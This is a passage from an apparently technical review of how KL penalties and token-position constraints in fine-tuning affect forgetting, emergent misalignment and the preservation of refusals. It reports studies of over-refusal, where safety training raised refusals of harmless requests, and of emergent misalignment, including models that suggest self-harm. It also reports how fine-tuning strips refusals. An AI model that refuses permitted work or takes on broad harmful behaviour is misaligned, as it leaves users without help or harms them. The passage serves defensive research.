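In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison at the same time and found a weaker link. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number puzzle Countdown. They tested each model on the other two tasks, competition math and two safety benchmarks. SFT used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while "Self-SFT" used correct answers from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with β = 0.05.

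The table gives results for the two smallest models. Each cell shows the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the forward KL on the trained task in parentheses.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52) | 26.2 (61) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39) | 28.9 (48) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (797) | 24.2 (1,255) | −0.6 (71) |
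| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25) | 6.2 (48) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896) | 29.5 (847) | 0.9 (35) |

The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, which squares to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. The R² of 0.71 is for a quadratic curve, which always fits at least as well as a line, but even allowing for that, the link is weaker here. GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, which accounts for much of the correlation. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six rows.

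Part of the difference probably comes from pooling results across tasks and models. Countdown produced far higher KLs than the other tasks under every method, so a single line through all the results fits poorly. After GRPO on Countdown, the Llama model had a KL of 71 nats and lost nothing, whereas after Self-SFT on MMLU, Qwen had a KL of only 3 and lost 14 points. Using the logarithm of KL raises the correlation only to about 0.62. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the training settings many times for one starting model, which makes a smooth curve easier to see. Chen and colleagues also estimated each KL from only 100 examples.

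The two results are compatible if KL on the new task predicts reasonably well which runs of one model on one task forget more, but the same KL can go with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. A developer could not then pick a KL target on one task and expect the same protection on another. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also starts from the premise that output KL alone does not fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on science questions with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's internal circuits than SFT did.

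### Whether the penalty itself prevents forgetting

Chen and colleagues tested the penalty by repeating GRPO without it (β = 0). The models gained and forgot about as much as before, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The researchers attribute the limited forgetting to training on the model's own current output rather than to the penalty. Self-SFT, which uses answers the model generated before training began, still caused severe forgetting. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data.

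They illustrate the effect with a policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Minimizing reverse KL to the target, as reinforcement learning does, moved the new-task curve into place and left the old one almost unchanged. Minimizing forward KL, as SFT does, took probability away from the old curve. With only one bell curve to cover both tasks, reverse KL instead lost slightly more of the old knowledge than forward KL did (0.70 against 0.64 of the overlap). *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) adds that the comparison also depends on the targets. In the two-curve case, the forward KL objective fits data from the new task alone, while the reverse KL objective fits a mixture that includes the old behavior.

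The network's structure also matters in real models. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds that low forgetting in robot-control models required a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own actions, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. Removing any one of these caused catastrophic forgetting.

In a harder test, Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO and no KL penalty, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 59.3% accuracy on each task just after learning it and 48.5% on all five at the end. With a KL penalty on the current task's prompts, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty reduced the average drop from 10.9 points to 6.5 at this size. Across three model sizes, though, it consistently slowed learning but did not consistently raise final accuracy.

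The proposed method penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This roughly substitutes for a KL penalty on the earlier prompts, which a developer may no longer have. Models trained this way averaged 69.7% just after each task and 67.3% at the end. GSPO, a related algorithm without this penalty, started from about the same level and ended at 55.9%. The protected models also had much lower KL on the earlier tasks' prompts. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped.

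### Safety after training on harmless tasks

Refusing dangerous requests is one of the skills a model can forget. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a theory of when RLVR preserves it. They group a model's possible responses to a prompt into paths, each with its own success rate g and safety rate s. Under the KL-penalized optimum, the average safety rate changes by at most

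|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β),

with both averages taken under the reference. If safety and success are statistically independent, the change is zero.

The theorem applies only to a policy that is optimal on the given prompt. Training on school math applies neither the reward nor the penalty to a request for dangerous instructions, so we cannot use the theorem to predict how the trained network will respond to one. Cho and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on five sets of unsafe prompts and report that RLVR maintained or improved safety. Their findings are useful evidence about how these networks generalize from math and code, but they do not confirm the theorem.

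### Emergent misalignment

The forgetting studies train on correct answers. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data poses a more difficult problem, *emergent misalignment*, in which the model becomes broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example by suggesting self-harm to a user who had asked about everyday life.

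Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why models become broadly misaligned when the training data require only narrow misalignment. They found that a model can learn to be harmful in just one domain, but only if training includes a KL penalty.

In early experiments, the team trained a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To keep the misalignment from spreading beyond medicine, the researchers wrote parallel questions in other fields, such as finance, with good and bad answers to each. During training, they penalized the KL between the original and fine-tuned models on this text. Because the text included bad answers, the penalty also covered states that an aligned model would seldom reach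 by itself. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

The researchers then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled what each model had learned to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change to the weights.
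- **Stability.** They replaced the learned weights x with √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
- **Further training.** They removed the KL penalty and continued training on medical data. The narrow models became broadly misaligned.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) describe the KL penalty as a fragile defense because a small amount of training without it undoes its effect. The penalty preserves general behavior while it is active, but the next developer to fine-tune the model may not use it.

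A weak penalty can also hide broad misalignment. Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers in the tests, but scaling up their learned weights made them broadly misaligned. They had learned the broad behavior too weakly for the test questions to reveal it. Scaling did not make models trained with a stronger penalty broadly misaligned.

One hypothesis for the broad solution's lower loss is that a narrow model must distinguish medical questions from other questions. If it misclassifies one medical question in 100 and gives the bad answer there a probability of only 0.001, those mistakes add 0.07 nats to its average loss. A model that gives bad advice everywhere avoids this loss because it doesn't need to classify the question.

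Other experiments suggest that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Constraining a model's internal features may reduce emergent misalignment only temporarily. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports reductions of up to 95%, but the misalignment returned during prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

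### A penalty on the harmful training data

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could compute a KL penalty on the customers' own data, without collecting extra prompts. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by adding λ · KL to the SFT loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful legal, medical or security advice, or on insecure code, with λ = 0.1. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers to eight open-ended general questions, each in three formats, and to questions from the training domain.

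The table compares the penalty with mixing a small amount of safe data into the training data. The paper's preferred method chooses examples whose answers are much less likely under misaligned models than under the aligned one, then discards refusals. A variant uses randomly chosen prompts with answers from the original model. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage in the training domain.

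| Training data | No safeguard | KL penalty | 5% selected safe data | 5% original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 2.5 / 23.4 |
| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 4.5 / 54.0 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 1.6 / 17.3 |
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 54.1 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by about 90% or more in every case, although it never applied to a general question. It also blocked part of what the data taught. This matters, even if a company might not mind losing harmful medical advice, because the researchers use the training-domain figure to check whether a safeguard stops the spread of a behavior or learning in general. Both kinds of safe data stopped most of the spread and left that figure intact.

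The penalty seems to reduce general misalignment more than it reduces the bad medical answers the model was trained to give. At λ = 0.03, general misalignment after medical training fell by half, to 10.3%, while bad medical answers stayed at 52.5%. At λ = 0.3, general misalignment fell to 0% and bad medical answers fell to 6.6%. Early experiments by Soligo's team suggest a reason. Their broadly misaligned model had about twice the KL of the narrowly misaligned one even on medical questions, so a penalty on medical prompts would favor the narrow solution.

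A simpler explanation is that the penalized models learned less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that general misalignment usually grows as training loss falls. A fairer test would stop unpenalized training when the model's in-domain figure matches the penalized model's, then compare the two models' answers to general questions.

Each figure in the table comes from one training run. The researchers list the legal result with λ = 0.1 a second time, with 3.0% general misalignment instead of 2.2%. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced general misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% after legal training and from 35.4% to 2.5% after medical training. Mixing in 5% selected data worked better than the penalty after legal training (4.0%) but worse after medical training (7.9%). Increasing the selected data to half the size of the fine-tuning set brought both below 0.5%.

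*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that measured emergent misalignment, and its apparent reversal by a few good examples, depended heavily on superficial properties of the data such as response length. That dependence could affect any comparison that mixes in safe data. Results on mixing already disagree. In early experiments by Soligo's team, a model still became broadly misaligned when five sixths of its data was good advice from other fields, while Kaczér's team saw large reductions in misalignment from adding 5% safe data. The two teams used different safe data and test conditions, and nobody has yet isolated which difference matters.

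### What the penalty costs on useful tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also measured whether the penalty interferes with harmless customization. In one test, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions with redefined symbols. When "+" meant multiply and "×" meant add, ordinary SFT reached 30% accuracy and the penalized model 0%. On two more heavily altered versions, SFT reached 34% and 38%, and the penalized model 1% and 0%. The penalty did no harm when the symbols had their usual meanings.

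Question answering in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, gave a different result. The original model scored 0%, SFT raised this to 41.6%, and SFT with the penalty reached 44.6%. The penalized figure comes from one run, but five runs of ordinary SFT varied by less than a percentage point. The answers are phrases from a passage in the model's input, so the original model may already give the right words a fair probability. In the altered arithmetic, by contrast, it gives a high probability to an answer that the new rules make wrong.

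The complete failure on arithmetic is still surprising. Suppose the data always contain a token that the original model gives a probability of 0.1%. With λ = 0.1, the stated loss is lowest when the new model gives that token a probability of 97% under a reverse KL penalty, or 91% under forward KL, so either penalty should allow substantial learning. The code may weight the KL term more heavily than the formula implies, or training may have stopped far from the optimum. As with the KL estimators in reinforcement learning, the coefficient alone is not enough to tell how strong a penalty is.

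The study's only reinforcement learning test trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 school math problems with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, averaged over three runs. At β = 1, it fell to 61%. The test measured how a KL penalty affects learning, not whether it prevents emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning.

### Choosing which prompts to penalize

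On training prompts, the KL penalty opposes the changes that the reward favors, so a stronger penalty means less learning. When the penalty is applied to prompts with no reward, the best policy there is the reference policy for any β above zero. A developer can therefore penalize changes on those prompts heavily without reducing what the model learns on the training task, except where shared weights mean that learning the task also changes behavior on those prompts.

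Mixing the original model's answers to other prompts into the training data is close to applying a KL penalty on those prompts, because SFT on the answers minimizes the forward KL from the original model. Kaczér's experiments therefore compare a penalty on the training prompts with one on other prompts, using the same model and data but different KL directions and penalty strengths. The penalty on the training prompts preserved most general behavior but also suppressed what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Mixing in the original model's answers preserved nearly as much general behavior and still let the model learn it.

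KL penalties on training prompts alone reduced emergent misalignment in SFT on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, but had little consistent effect on forgetting in reinforcement learning. Penalties on other prompts come closer to holding chosen behavior fixed while a model learns something else, but the protection lasted only while the penalty was applied, and the tests covered a few dozen questions. None of these studies combined KL penalties on both sets of prompts, so the benefit of doing so is unknown. Even matching the reference model perfectly on every prompt would preserve any bad behavior it has in situations unlike its training data.

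All these penalties also apply the same coefficient to every token in a response, although the first few tokens may determine whether the model refuses a request or complies.

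## Holding refusals fixed at chosen token positions

A refusal usually shows in the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training also changes a model most at those tokens, a pattern they called *shallow safety alignment*. If a few early tokens determine whether a model refuses, a developer could keep the model's predictions for those tokens close to the reference model's and let the rest of the response change.

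### Where safety training changes a model

The researchers compared the chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, had another model write harmful answers to them, and computed KL(chat ‖ base) at each token of those answers. For both models, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, where the chat model's predictions stayed close to the base model's.

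Llama's chat model answered 96% of the requests with a refusal that began "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's answered 97% with one that began "I am unable". To measure the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with them and let the models write the rest. Llama's base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests without a supplied opening, 14.4% after "I apologize", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%.

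The base models had learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows a refusal. Once a refusal has begun, the reference continues it, so the later tokens need little change. Llama's base model already avoided harm in 31.4% of its responses, so raising that to 100% can take as little as ln(1/0.314), or about 1.2 nats, of total KL. A few tokens can easily account for that much, although chat training also changes tone and format, which adds more.

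This explains the low KL after a refusal has begun, but not the low KL in the middle of a harmful answer, where a change would be useful. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective reweights the reference in every state, so it would include that change. Suppose a safe response gets a reward of 1 and a harmful one gets 0, β is 0.1, and the reference recovers from a harmful opening 5% of the time. The optimal policy would recover 99.9% of the time. But if the trained policy opens harmfully only once in 10,000 responses, failing to learn the recovery lowers the objective by just 0.00007, and training almost never samples a state where the policy could learn it. Qi and colleagues give this explanation for reinforcement learning. For SFT, they point out that people don't naturally write answers that start out harmful and then refuse.

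Safety that depends on how a response opens is easily lost. If the response doesn't start with a refusal, it can continue much as the base model's would. Further fine-tuning can also erase the refusals, sometimes even when the data are harmless. Chat models assign high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data often start directly with the answer, so the first tokens produce large gradients. The researchers suspect that these updates also disturb refusals. When they trained Llama's chat model to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates, and hundreds of further updates added little.

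### A constraint strength for each position

An ordinary KL penalty charges the same price per nat in every state. Qi and colleagues designed an SFT loss with a separate coefficient βₜ for each token position t. Let R be the new model's probability for the training example's token at that position, divided by the aligned model's. The loss for the token is

(2/βₜ) · ln( 1 + R^(−βₜ) ).

Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by the weight

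w = 2 / ( 1 + R^βₜ ).

Training starts with R = 1 and therefore w = 1, whatever the value of βₜ. As the token becomes more likely, the weight falls, and it falls faster when βₜ is large:

| βₜ | Token twice as likely | 10 times as likely | 1,000 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |

At βₜ = 2, training almost stops raising a token's probability once the token is ten times as likely as it was under the aligned model. A compliant opening that had a one-in-a-million chance under the aligned model therefore stays rare. As βₜ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and the loss becomes the ordinary SFT loss plus a constant.

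For very large βₜ, the loss approaches 2 · max(−ln R, 0), which penalizes making the example's token less likely than before but does not reward making it more likely. If every token can appear in the data at that state, the loss is zero only when no token has become less likely. Because probabilities sum to 1, no token can have become more likely either, so minimizing the loss keeps the distribution at that position unchanged.

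The loss comes from a reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty of strength βₜ at each position, but it is only a bound on that objective. The weight w is never negative, so the loss slows the rise in a token's probability but doesn't reverse it.

The experiments use a βₜ of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table gives results for Llama's chat model after separate training runs on 100 harmful answers, on conversation summaries and on school math. All figures are percentages, and the summary score measures word overlap with a human-written summary.

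| Training | Harmful responses after harmful data | Harmful responses after summaries | Summary score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 88.9 | 23.4 | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| Strong constraint on first five tokens | 4.6 | 3.2 | 50.1 | 37.4 |
| βₜ = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2 | 3.9 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| βₜ = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2 | 3.5 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| βₜ = 2 everywhere | 0.5 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 |

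Constraining the first five tokens preserved most refusals but lowered scores by 1.6 points in summarization and 4.3 in math. Applying the same strong constraint to every token was even safer, but it left the model worse at math than before training. When Gemma's chat model was trained on harmful data, the early constraint reduced harmful responses from 81.6% to 1.9%. It did not lower that model's math score. With the early constraint, training on two other kinds of harmful data left harmful response rates between 2% and 11% across the two models.

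Some of this protection came from learning-rate warmup. Because the constraint has no effect at first, the constrained runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, while the ordinary SFT runs in the table did not. After training on harmful data, the constrained model gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with warmup and 29.1% without it. Warmup did not help ordinary SFT on the same data, where the rate was 89.4%, so the constraint was essential there. After training on harmless summaries, however, ordinary SFT with warmup had a rate of 3.8%, almost as low as with the constraint, so warmup accounts for nearly all the benefit in that case.

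These runs don't fully separate the effect of the constraint's position from the effect of its overall strength. A run with the coefficients reversed, weak on the first five tokens and strong on the rest, would test the effect of position more directly.

### Which tokens to constrain, and toward what

Refusals also contain characteristic words beyond the fifth token. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a method called PACT to constrain such words wherever they might occur. To find these words, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to harmful requests and measured how much more probability it gave each vocabulary token than its base model did, averaged over all positions. The top 50 tokens included "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant".

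The researchers then made these tokens more likely in the base model by multiplying their odds against other tokens by about 148. The rate of harmful responses fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens produced a rate of 35.0%. The test used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have done equally well.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty on these 50 tokens at every position in the response. The penalty's target gives more weight to the tokens that most distinguish the aligned model from its base. If two tokens are equally likely under the reference and their weights are 3 to 1, the target makes the first three times as likely as the second. The penalty therefore pushes the model toward typical refusal words as well as keeping it close to the reference.

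PACT also changes the reference predictions. In a harmful training example, the reference model is given part of a harmful answer and, if its alignment is shallow, predicts a harmful continuation. Matching those predictions does little to preserve refusals. PACT therefore mixes in the reference model's predictions given only the response so far, without the request.

The table shows the effect of adding each part in turn, after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news classification with 10% harmful data. StrongREJECT and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests, and their columns give the percentage of harmful responses.

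| Penalty | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 36.7 | 73.0 | 89.3 |
| KL on the 50 tokens only | 25.9 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| Plus token weights | 18.9 | 51.5 | 89.2 |
| Plus reference without the request | 6.7 | 10.5 | 88.7 |
| Plus less mixing at later positions | 5.8 | 13.5 | 89.1 |

Changing the reference brought the largest improvement on HarmBench, from 51.5% to 10.5%. The choice of reference apparently mattered more than the choice of tokens, although the contribution of each may depend on the order in which the researchers added them.

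Wang and colleagues also compared PACT with the method that constrains early positions. After math training with 10% harmful data, the Qwen model gave harmful responses to 29.5% of HarmBench requests with PACT and 80.0% with the early-position constraint. Its math accuracy was 80.9% with PACT and 56.0% with the early-position constraint. After training on news classification, the harmful rates were 13.5% with PACT and 45.5% with the early-position constraint, and accuracy was nearly equal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful rate after math training was zero with PACT and 78.5% with the early-position constraint, but math accuracy was about two points lower with PACT.

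The early-position constraint did far better in its original tests than in the PACT comparison. The original tests made at most about 50 updates on harmful data, with 64 examples per update, while the PACT comparison made 7,500 updates with two examples per update. If a loss slows drift without reversing it, the drift may build up over that many updates. The tests also used different models and data, and a fair comparison would need the same warmup.

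Another option is to leave the user's data unconstrained and apply the penalty elsewhere. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute KL(reference ‖ new) on 100 separate harmful requests with safe answers. If the gradient g for the user's task conflicts with the gradient a for this alignment loss, so that g · a is negative, they replace g with

g − ( g · a / |a|² ) · a.

To a first approximation, the task's part of the update then leaves the alignment loss unchanged. The correction removes little of the task gradient. Even when all the user's data were harmful, the cosine between the task and alignment gradients was only −0.16, so the corrected gradient would be almost 99% as long as the original.

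The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to classify sentiment on data containing 5% to 25% harmful examples. SafeGrad kept harmful responses between 3.3% and 4.4%, compared with 34.9% to 54.1% for ordinary SFT, and average task accuracy fell by 0.6 points. With 20% harmful data, mixing safe answers into training gave a harmful response rate of 32.7%. Imitating the safe answers with the gradient correction lowered the rate to 11.7%, and replacing imitation with the KL loss lowered it to 4.4%.

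The KL loss also needed less data than imitation. With ten alignment examples, the harmful rate was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with imitation, probably because the reference's full distribution at each token carries more information than one written answer. But the KL loss used about twice as much GPU memory-time. Because the safe answers contain no harmful openings, this method preserves existing refusals but does not directly teach a model to recover from a harmful start.

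### Training that changes more of the response

Safety training can also change a model's predictions beyond the opening tokens of a response. In the same 2024 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat model on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. This raised the KL from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. After 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time and the retrained model 4.5%. A general measure of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

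In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended safety training to models that write out their reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to reward an explicit assessment of the request, harmless reasoning and answers, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice. They report that KL from the original model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average performance on math, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%.

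After training, the same 7-billion-parameter model also refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests, up from 4.7% before. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had the model make an explicit decision in each turn of a conversation. It writes an assessment of the user's intent, then "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its last decision matches the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless. On five sets of harmful conversations, this raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Instructions to use this format, without training, gave 66.3% and 71.8%. Refusals of harmless requests rose here too, from 10.0% to 20.4%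 for Llama on one test.

The researchers report that training changed the model throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and little afterward. But they measured KL on the original model's reply, which contains neither an assessment nor a decision. KL peaks at the positions where the trained model would normally write its decision. Later in the reply, both models are continuing the same ordinary text, which may be why their predictions converge.

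### What the position of KL says about robustness

A low KL at late positions means different things depending on the text. After a refusal has begun, it may mean that the reference already behaved well and didn't need to change. In the middle of a harmful answer, it means that the aligned model would continue much as the base model would, which is a weakness if the base model would continue harmfully. We therefore can't infer how the model behaves on one kind of text from a KL profile averaged over another.

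In experiments with *ShallowDefend*, Ma and colleagues wrote the assessment and decision themselves and let the model write only the reply. When they set the decision to "REFUSE", even the untrained models were always safe. When they set it to "COMPLY", the untrained models became much less safe, and the trained models were far safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decisions, although the measured KL declined after the decision.

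KL counts changes in wording and format as well as substance, so high KL at late positions does not prove safety either. If a model chooses between two equally harmful phrasings, and training shifts their probabilities from 50% each to 99% and 1%, that adds 0.64 nats without making the response any safer. The sustained KL in Sun and colleagues' models could partly reflect the new format of their reasoning, so the models' safety scores are better evidence that their behavior improved.

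The most direct test is to put the model in the state in question and observe what it does. Ma and colleagues did this by placing the start of a harmful reply after a "REFUSE" decision. With the same training method, the trained Llama model stayed safe much longer than the untrained one, but the trained Qwen3 model improved only slightly.

### Depth and protection against later fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the model they had taught to recover from harmful openings would still do so after further fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after that fine-tuning.

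| Starting model and training method | Harmful answers | Conversation summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model, ordinary SFT | 88.9 | 23.4 |
| Original chat model, early tokens constrained | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Model trained to recover, ordinary SFT | 55.2 | 2.1 |
| Model trained to recover, early tokens constrained | 5.2 | 1.2 |

Deeper training protected the model well when the new data were harmless, but much less when they were harmful. The constraint protected both models against harmful data, and adding deeper training gave no consistent further gain. Unlike the constraint, deeper training doesn't depend on the next developer's cooperation, but later updates can overwrite it. The experiments with *SAVeR²* and *ShallowDefend* did not include later fine-tuning, so their profiles and safety scores don't measure whether the protection would survive it.

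The fine-tuning tests also mostly count harmful answers to dangerous requests. They could miss emergent misalignment in answers to ordinary questions, where there is no refusal to hold fixed.

### Harmful choices without a fixed position

Refusals are unusually easy to locate, whereas in models trained to reason about math, large changes were scattered throughout the response. Long agent tasks are likely to be even harder, and none of these methods has been tested on a model that uses tools over hundreds of steps. The longest conversations used to train *ShallowDefend* had seven turns, with the user's messages written in advance.

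Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls while tidying a company's files, and one of them deletes the only backup. A constraint on the first five tokens of the task would have ended long before that call. Restarting the constraint at every call might cover the tool's name but not the file path that makes the call harmful. PACT's list of refusal words would not help with a command such as "delete", which the agent also uses in its ordinary work.

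An explicit decision before each call could be easier to adapt, because it gives every action a fixed place for a safety judgment. But *ShallowDefend* trains that judgment with one label per conversation and a reward only at the final turn, where the harmful request culminates. An agent's harmful call could come at any step, so training would need to identify which decisions were wrong. If many calls were each acceptable alone but harmful together, even correct labels for individual calls would not reveal the harm.

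## How developers use the penalty in large training runs

The fine-tuning studies tested whether a KL penalty could preserve aligned behavior. Developers of large models choose the penalty's strength mainly for its effect on reward and stability, and since 2025 many have weakened or dropped the penalty.

### From a tuned penalty to none

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF language model, with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward. To compare penalty coefficients, OpenAI asked people to rate the resulting models' answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. The penalty did not prevent all forgetting, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that OpenAI also mixed in training on ordinary text to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

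The Chinese developer DeepSeek moved the penalty from the reward to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains that this keeps the penalty out of the calculation that compares each response with its group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for both R1 and R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the penalty allowed a large change in behavior.

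Other developers removed the penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) lists removing the penalty among DAPO's changes to GRPO. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removed it from every stage of reinforcement learning, including the one that used a learned reward model. Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) removed it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of the two GPUs used.

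Lambert describes one direct comparison, from TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so he and his colleagues set β to 0 in the final recipe. He also reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot uses no KL penalty to train its recent Kimi models.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength, because DeepSeek found that different domains benefited from different strengths and that a weak penalty or none could work best in domains such as math. The same training stage covered reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, so using one coefficient for all three would have been a compromise. DeepSeek also corrected the k3 estimator with an importance weight to prevent unstable updates.

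Some recent reports give less detail. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists batch sizes, response lengths and other GRPO settings, but no KL coefficient. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) refers readers to an earlier NVIDIA report for most of its algorithm, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its settings as close to those of earlier DeepSeek models. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), by contrast, states that its five training runs had no KL term. Those runs trained only a small add-on to the weights, which restricts how the weights can change but doesn't limit how much the model's behavior can change.

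*Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) turned the penalty off but still measured the divergence from the reference, which stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps. How much the policy could have changed depends on whether that figure is a total for each response or an average per token. If it is a total of 0.3 nats, no event's probability can have changed by more than 39 percentage points. If it is an average per token, the divergence over a 1,000-token response could be close to 300 nats.

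In the table, a dash marks a setting that does not apply or for which no figure is available.

| Model or recipe | Date | Coefficient | Where the penalty enters | Reference reset during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | 0.01–0.02 worked best | Reward | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 (first RL stage) | January 2025 | 0.001 | Loss | Every 400 steps |
| DAPO | 2025 | None | – | – |
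| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Varies by domain | Loss | – |
| Nemotron-Cascade | December 2025 | None | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | Not given | – | – |
| GLM-5 (reasoning stage) | February 2026 | None | – | – |
| Leum-VL | March 2026 | None | – | – |
| Aryabhata 2 | May 2026 | None | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 (specialist models) | June 2026 | Not given | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Not given | – | – |
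| TMax | June 2026 | None | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | None | – | – |
| Five runs on Nemotron 3.5 Super | November 2026 | None | – | – |

The table contains few of the strongest current models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about how they train them. Readers also can't tell from the table what the penalty did in each run, because most developers changed the clipping, data and reward at the same time. The few comparisons developers describe measure reward, benchmark performance or people's ratings of answers. A developer could find that removing the penalty raises math scores without learning whether it also changes how the model responds to dangerous requests.

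### Why the coefficients are not comparable

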